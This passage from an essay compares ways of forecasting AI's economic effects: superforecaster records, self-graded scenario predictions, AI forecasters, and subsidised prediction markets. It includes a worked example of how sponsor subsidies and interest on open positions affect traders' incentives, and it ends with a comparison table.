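These results are serious evidence against the superforecasters' record on AI, but they are fewer independent tests than they appear to be in the table, because one wrong assumption about the pace of progress could produce most of the errors. Someone who expected everything to go fast would have scored well. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The results from these 18 months are therefore better evidence of who understood the trend in AI abilities than of who will be right about the economy in 2035.

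Forecasters can also publish a detailed prediction and grade it themselves. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described very rapid progress year by year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. Readers got useful feedback within a year even though no money was at stake, partly because the predictions were specific and the forecasters were willing to report their own errors.

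AI may soon make forecasts much cheaper. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI forecasters had probably caught up with skilled humans on its ForecastBench test. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). If AI can do similar research for much less, it matters less that few people have a reason to do it. But these tests use questions that resolve fairly soon, so nobody can yet know whether AI's ten-year forecasts are any good. Alexander says researchers also still need to find out how well AI does on other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election.

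### Subsidised markets

Sponsors could also pay people to trade on the questions they want answered. Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that AI labs, large technology companies and donors fund markets on AI's economic effects. Some contracts would cover employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. These would resolve on official US statistics, which cover about 830 occupations. Other contracts would cover AI abilities. If traders expected rapid progress in AI but little change in employment, readers could infer that traders expected businesses to adopt AI slowly.

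The proposal comes partly from dissatisfaction with surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute paid economists to answer detailed questions about AI and growth, and found wide disagreement. AI experts generally expected faster growth than economists did. But Empiricrafting notes that the economists had essentially nothing to lose by being wrong. Existing tournaments offer only modest rewards. A Metaculus employee replied that Metaculus's tournament on AI and jobs has a $35,000 prize pool, with $30,000 of it for accuracy.

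A sponsor can offer to both buy and sell a contract, or pay other people to do so. This lets traders buy and sell at reasonable prices before the market has many participants. In a design by Robin Hanson, a program always offers to trade and raises the price of a contract as people buy it. The sponsor covers the program's losses, which have a fixed maximum.

Suppose the sponsor of a yes-or-no contract is willing to lose up to about $6,900, and the price starts at $0.50. Someone whose research leads her to believe the probability of "yes" is 70% could spend about $5,100 to push the price up to $0.70, for an expected profit of about $820. That profit is attractive if the contract resolves next month. If it resolves in five years, the $5,100 could have earned about $1,400 elsewhere at 5% a year. Unless she earns interest on her stake, she should stop buying when the price reaches about $0.55,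 and her expected gain over investing elsewhere would be only about $60.

A larger subsidy increases her profit and her stake in the same proportion, so she would still stop buying at $0.55. To give her an expected gain of $5,000 over investing elsewhere, the sponsor would have to risk up to about $580,000. If the market paid 3.50% interest on open positions, as Kalshi does, she would keep buying until about $0.65, and the sponsor would have to risk up to about $73,000 for the same gain. So for long contracts, a sponsor should probably pay interest before spending more on the subsidy. Even with interest, most of the reward goes to whoever corrects the price first, and someone who finishes the same months of research second may earn nothing.

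More trading may improve accuracy on longer questions. Asterisk (2026) reports an analysis of 6,797 potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket by the head of an AI forecasting company. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but there was no clear relationship among shorter ones. A subsidy might not have the same effect, because popular questions may differ from neglected ones in other ways. Trading in the AI markets totaled about $25 million, mostly on which company would lead a public ranking on a given date, and the analyst judged these markets too poor in quality to help anyone make a decision.

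Better forecasts may also go unused. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. They attracted only about $8,000 each, and hospitals and public health agencies don't seem to have used them. A sponsor with a specific decision to make might get more from paying a few researchers upfront and scoring their shorter-term forecasts as they resolve. The researchers wouldn't have to lock up any money. But the sponsor would have to choose them well, whereas a market lets anyone who knows something take part.

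The table compares these methods with a bet between two people.

| Method | What is at stake | Speed of feedback | How specific it is | Link to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person bet | An agreed sum and reputation | Usually only at resolution | Covers exactly the agreed claim | Direct, if the loser pays |
| AI shares | The money invested | Daily | Mixes AI progress with profits, competition and interest rates | Indirect |
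| Long-term bonds | The money lent or borrowed | Daily | Affected by almost everything in the economy | Indirect, and economists dispute the direction |
| Survey or public forecast | Reputation at most | At resolution, if anyone checks | Can give a full range of probabilities | None unless someone scores it |
| Scored tournament | Time, reputation and a possible prize | At resolution | Can give a full range of probabilities | Direct, but the rewards are small |
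| Subsidised market | Traders' stakes and the sponsor's money | Daily prices, with payment at resolution | Covers exactly the contract's terms | Direct, but a long wait distorts the price |
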